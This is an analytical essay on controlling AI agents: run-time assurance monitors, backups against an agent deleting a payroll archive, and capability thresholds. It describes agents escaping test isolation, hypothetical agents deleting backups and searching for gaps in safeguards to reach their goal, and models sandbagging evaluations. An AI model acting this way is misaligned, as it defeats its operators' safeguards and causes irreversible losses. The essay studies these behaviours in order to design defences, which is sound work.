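*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the main obstacle. A system might reason that because its own reasoning is sound and its successor thinks the same way, the successor's reasoning must be sound too. Results in logic from the 1930s show that a formal system which accepts this kind of argument becomes inconsistent. Researchers had found partial solutions in toy models, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) still described these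 as covering only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as one that settles for any outcome above a set threshold. The solutions cannot yet be used to decide whether to approve a product.

People who cannot predict a system's behaviour can try to restrict the environment it acts in. According to Arbital, superior ability may stop mattering when a task is simple and closed enough. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. He adds that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves on the board but can be sure that the program will not upset the board.

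Yudkowsky also warns that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated physical world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an evolutionary search procedure had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used tracks on the computer's circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this possibility. Agents in OpenAI's hacking test also reached Hugging Face by a route that the designers of the test's isolation had not considered.

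### A simple component that takes over

Aviation engineers already limit harm from controllers whose behaviour they cannot verify. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

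*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A monitor watches the machine's state and the commands of its main controller, which may be a person, a conventional program or a trained model. When those commands would lead to danger, a backup changes or replaces them. The F-16's system projects the path the aircraft would follow in its standard recovery manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes within a margin of the terrain. It does this without information about why the pilot is diving or a prediction of what he will do next.

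The monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable, so its designers distinguish states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from states that are actually safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. If *d* is the distance to an obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the hardest available braking, the car is safe only while

*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

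A monitor that enforces this rule brakes when the two sides become equal. In Tempe, the car was already outside the safe states for its own braking limit when Uber's software detected the emergency.

The advantage of this design is that engineers only have to prove things about the monitor and the backup. The proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. By contrast, a record of test runs without failures loses much of its value whenever a new model replaces the old one.

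*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, where a simpler controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design while a complex one flies it. In *GURU* (2026), AI agents take the place of the complex controller, a rules engine decides whether to accept their proposals, and a validated algorithm is the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers need not verify the backup in advance if they check its commands as the system runs. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

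Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and it lapses if the real machine departs much from that model. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The F-16's designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. The extra component also adds cost, more parts that can fail and another target for attackers. It needs checking too, so designers usually keep it simple enough to verify.

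An office agent differs from an aircraft in two ways that weaken the method. First, instruments can measure altitude, and a small program can check whether a folder has a second copy, but no small program can check whether an email misleads a customer. The method therefore works only for harms that somebody can define precisely. Second, the F-16's pilots were never trying to get past the system, but an agent might. The system's requirements included a way for the pilot to turn it off, which helped pilots trust it. If an agent is the main controller, an off switch it can reach is a defect, and only the manager should have one.

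Least privilege limits harm in a similar way, since an agent with no access to the payroll cannot delete it, however it behaves. For agents whose jobs need broad access, a company can instead restrict irreversible actions.

### The price of an undo

Suppose the company lets its agent delete what it likes but stores a copy of every deleted folder on another machine. Staff can restore the payroll archive from that copy at a cost of $2,000, and the copy turns out to be missing or unreadable 1 per cent of the time. The expected loss each time the agent deletes the archive is then

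0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $400,000 = $1,980 + $4,000 = $5,980

The remaining expected loss per deletion is about 1.5 per cent of the original $400,000. Two-thirds of it, $4,000, comes from the 1 in 100 cases where the safeguard fails. Halving the safeguard's failure rate would save $1,990 per deletion, while halving the cost of a restoration would save only $990.

At the earlier rate of 0.1825 deletions a year, the safeguard cuts the expected annual loss from $73,000 to about $1,090. The company also no longer needs a good estimate of that rate. Even if the agent deleted the archive twelve times a year, 66 times as often as expected, the annual loss would be about $71,800, still less than the $73,000 expected without the safeguard.

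In exchange, the company now needs a good estimate of how often the safeguard fails.

| Chance that the safeguard fails | Expected loss per deletion | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,980 | $1,090 |
| 5% | $21,900 | $4,000 |
| 20% | $81,600 | $14,900 |
| 55% | $220,900 | $40,300 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $73,000 |

By the table's figures, the safeguard would have to fail more than half the time before the agent cost the company as much as the attackers do. But, as with the recycle bin, the relevant chance of failure is the one when the agent deletes the archive, not the one on ordinary days, and a capable agent can raise that chance without intending harm.

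One reason the agent might delete the stored copies is that doing so serves its goal. If the copies count towards the 80 per cent limit, deleting a folder frees no space unless its copies are deleted too. A crude agent might never discover this, but a more capable one would work out how the server stores its copies and delete them, because that is the efficient way to do its job.

An agent can also get past a safeguard by searching for gaps. If there were 1,000 ways to remove a file from the server and the safeguard covered 990 of them, an agent that chose a way at random would get past it one time in a hundred. An agent that kept trying until it had freed some space would almost certainly use one of the ten ways the designers missed. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts did. Touzet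 and colleagues warn against assuming independence, using the example of a phishing detector. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so a model that treats the next attempt as independent of them underestimates the risk of a breach.

Identical safeguards can also fail together, just as identical agents can. According to *GURU*, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that simultaneous failures come mainly from faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use components of different design. If all 5,000 of the manufacturer's customers relied on the same safeguard, a gap in it would be open to every one of their agents.

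The company can address these problems by storing the copies on a machine that the agent's account cannot reach and leaving them out of the disk-space target. It can also run trials in which it tells the agent to destroy a dummy record permanently, and use the failure rate from those trials in the calculation instead of the one from ordinary days. However, copies cannot reverse some harms, such as the agent emailing the payroll to a stranger. And if the company discards old copies after a month and the staff discover the archive's deletion only after that, the archive is lost even though the safeguard worked as designed.

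### Fixed guarantees in other industries

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, compared how five industries manage risks of this size and found that all five combine two kinds of analysis. A *deterministic* analysis tests whether the system withstands a particular bad event, regardless of how likely the event is, and gives a pass or a fail. A *probabilistic* analysis estimates how likely a wide range of accidents are and how much harm they would do.

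| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive listed accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, under worst-case assumptions | Estimates of how often the core would suffer damage, from thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
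| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Estimates of yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must show that they can withstand a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Estimates of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a few days |
| Submarines (US Navy) | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for novel hazards, such as fires in new lithium-ion batteries |

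The pattern is clearest for reactors, aircraft and submarines. Cybersecurity fits the comparison poorly because a severity score for a software weakness guarantees nothing. Touzet and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the probability of some AI harms must be zero. The engine requirement ensures that an aircraft survives one engine failure, but the aircraft can still crash in other ways. Similarly, the company removes only one route to disaster when it puts its backups beyond the agent's reach.

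Touzet and colleagues argue that current AI is too opaque for this kind of guarantee. Engineers can list a reactor's credible accidents and use physics to work out whether it survives them, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and its parts are hard to check separately. Some disasters, such as losing control of a system, are impossible to test directly. Models also find ways round safety rules, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

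This argument is persuasive for guarantees about what a model will do, but weaker for guarantees about what its surroundings will allow. A server can block the deletion of a folder that has no backup, even if nobody understands the model that sent the request. Of the reasons given, only the tendency to find ways round rules counts directly against limits of this kind, and it is also why the company cannot rely on its 1 per cent figure. For a general-purpose system, the harder problem may be writing the limits in the first place, as it is for hazard analysis.

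### Capability thresholds

Many AI developers publish scores for what their models can do, such as the share of hacking exercises a model completes. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk. A score is something to feed into a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would use the ability, against what target and how harm would follow. An agent that can find an administrator's password in eight attempts out of ten gets the same score whether its server holds temporary files or the only copy of the payroll. They quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that shows what is missing:

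P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Capability tests measure only the first factor. To estimate the others, in a 2025 study described by Touzet and colleagues, Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. Murray then asked them how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This turns a score into a probability, but the probability depends on the experts' judgement.

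In the 2025 versions of their safety policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind nevertheless set capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The same formula supports such thresholds, because the product can never be larger than its first factor. If good tests put the chance that a model can help build a particular weapon at one in 1,000, the probability of harm by that route is at most one in 1,000, and the developer does not have to predict what any user will do. Developers can also test a capability before release, whereas misuse and harm depend on people outside the company. A threshold fixed in advance is probably harder to dismiss than a probability estimated by a company that wants to release the model.

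This argument works only while a model is below the threshold. Once the capability clearly exists, the first factor is close to 1 and no longer sets a useful limit, so the developer needs estimates of the other two factors. The argument also depends on tests that reveal everything a model can do. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk estimates may become less reliable if models routinely "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability.

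Thresholds also apply only to abilities that somebody considers dangerous. The agent that destroyed the payroll archive needed only the ability to delete a folder, which nearly every useful agent has. The loss depended on the company giving the agent access to the archive and keeping no second copy, and no test of the model would have measured either.
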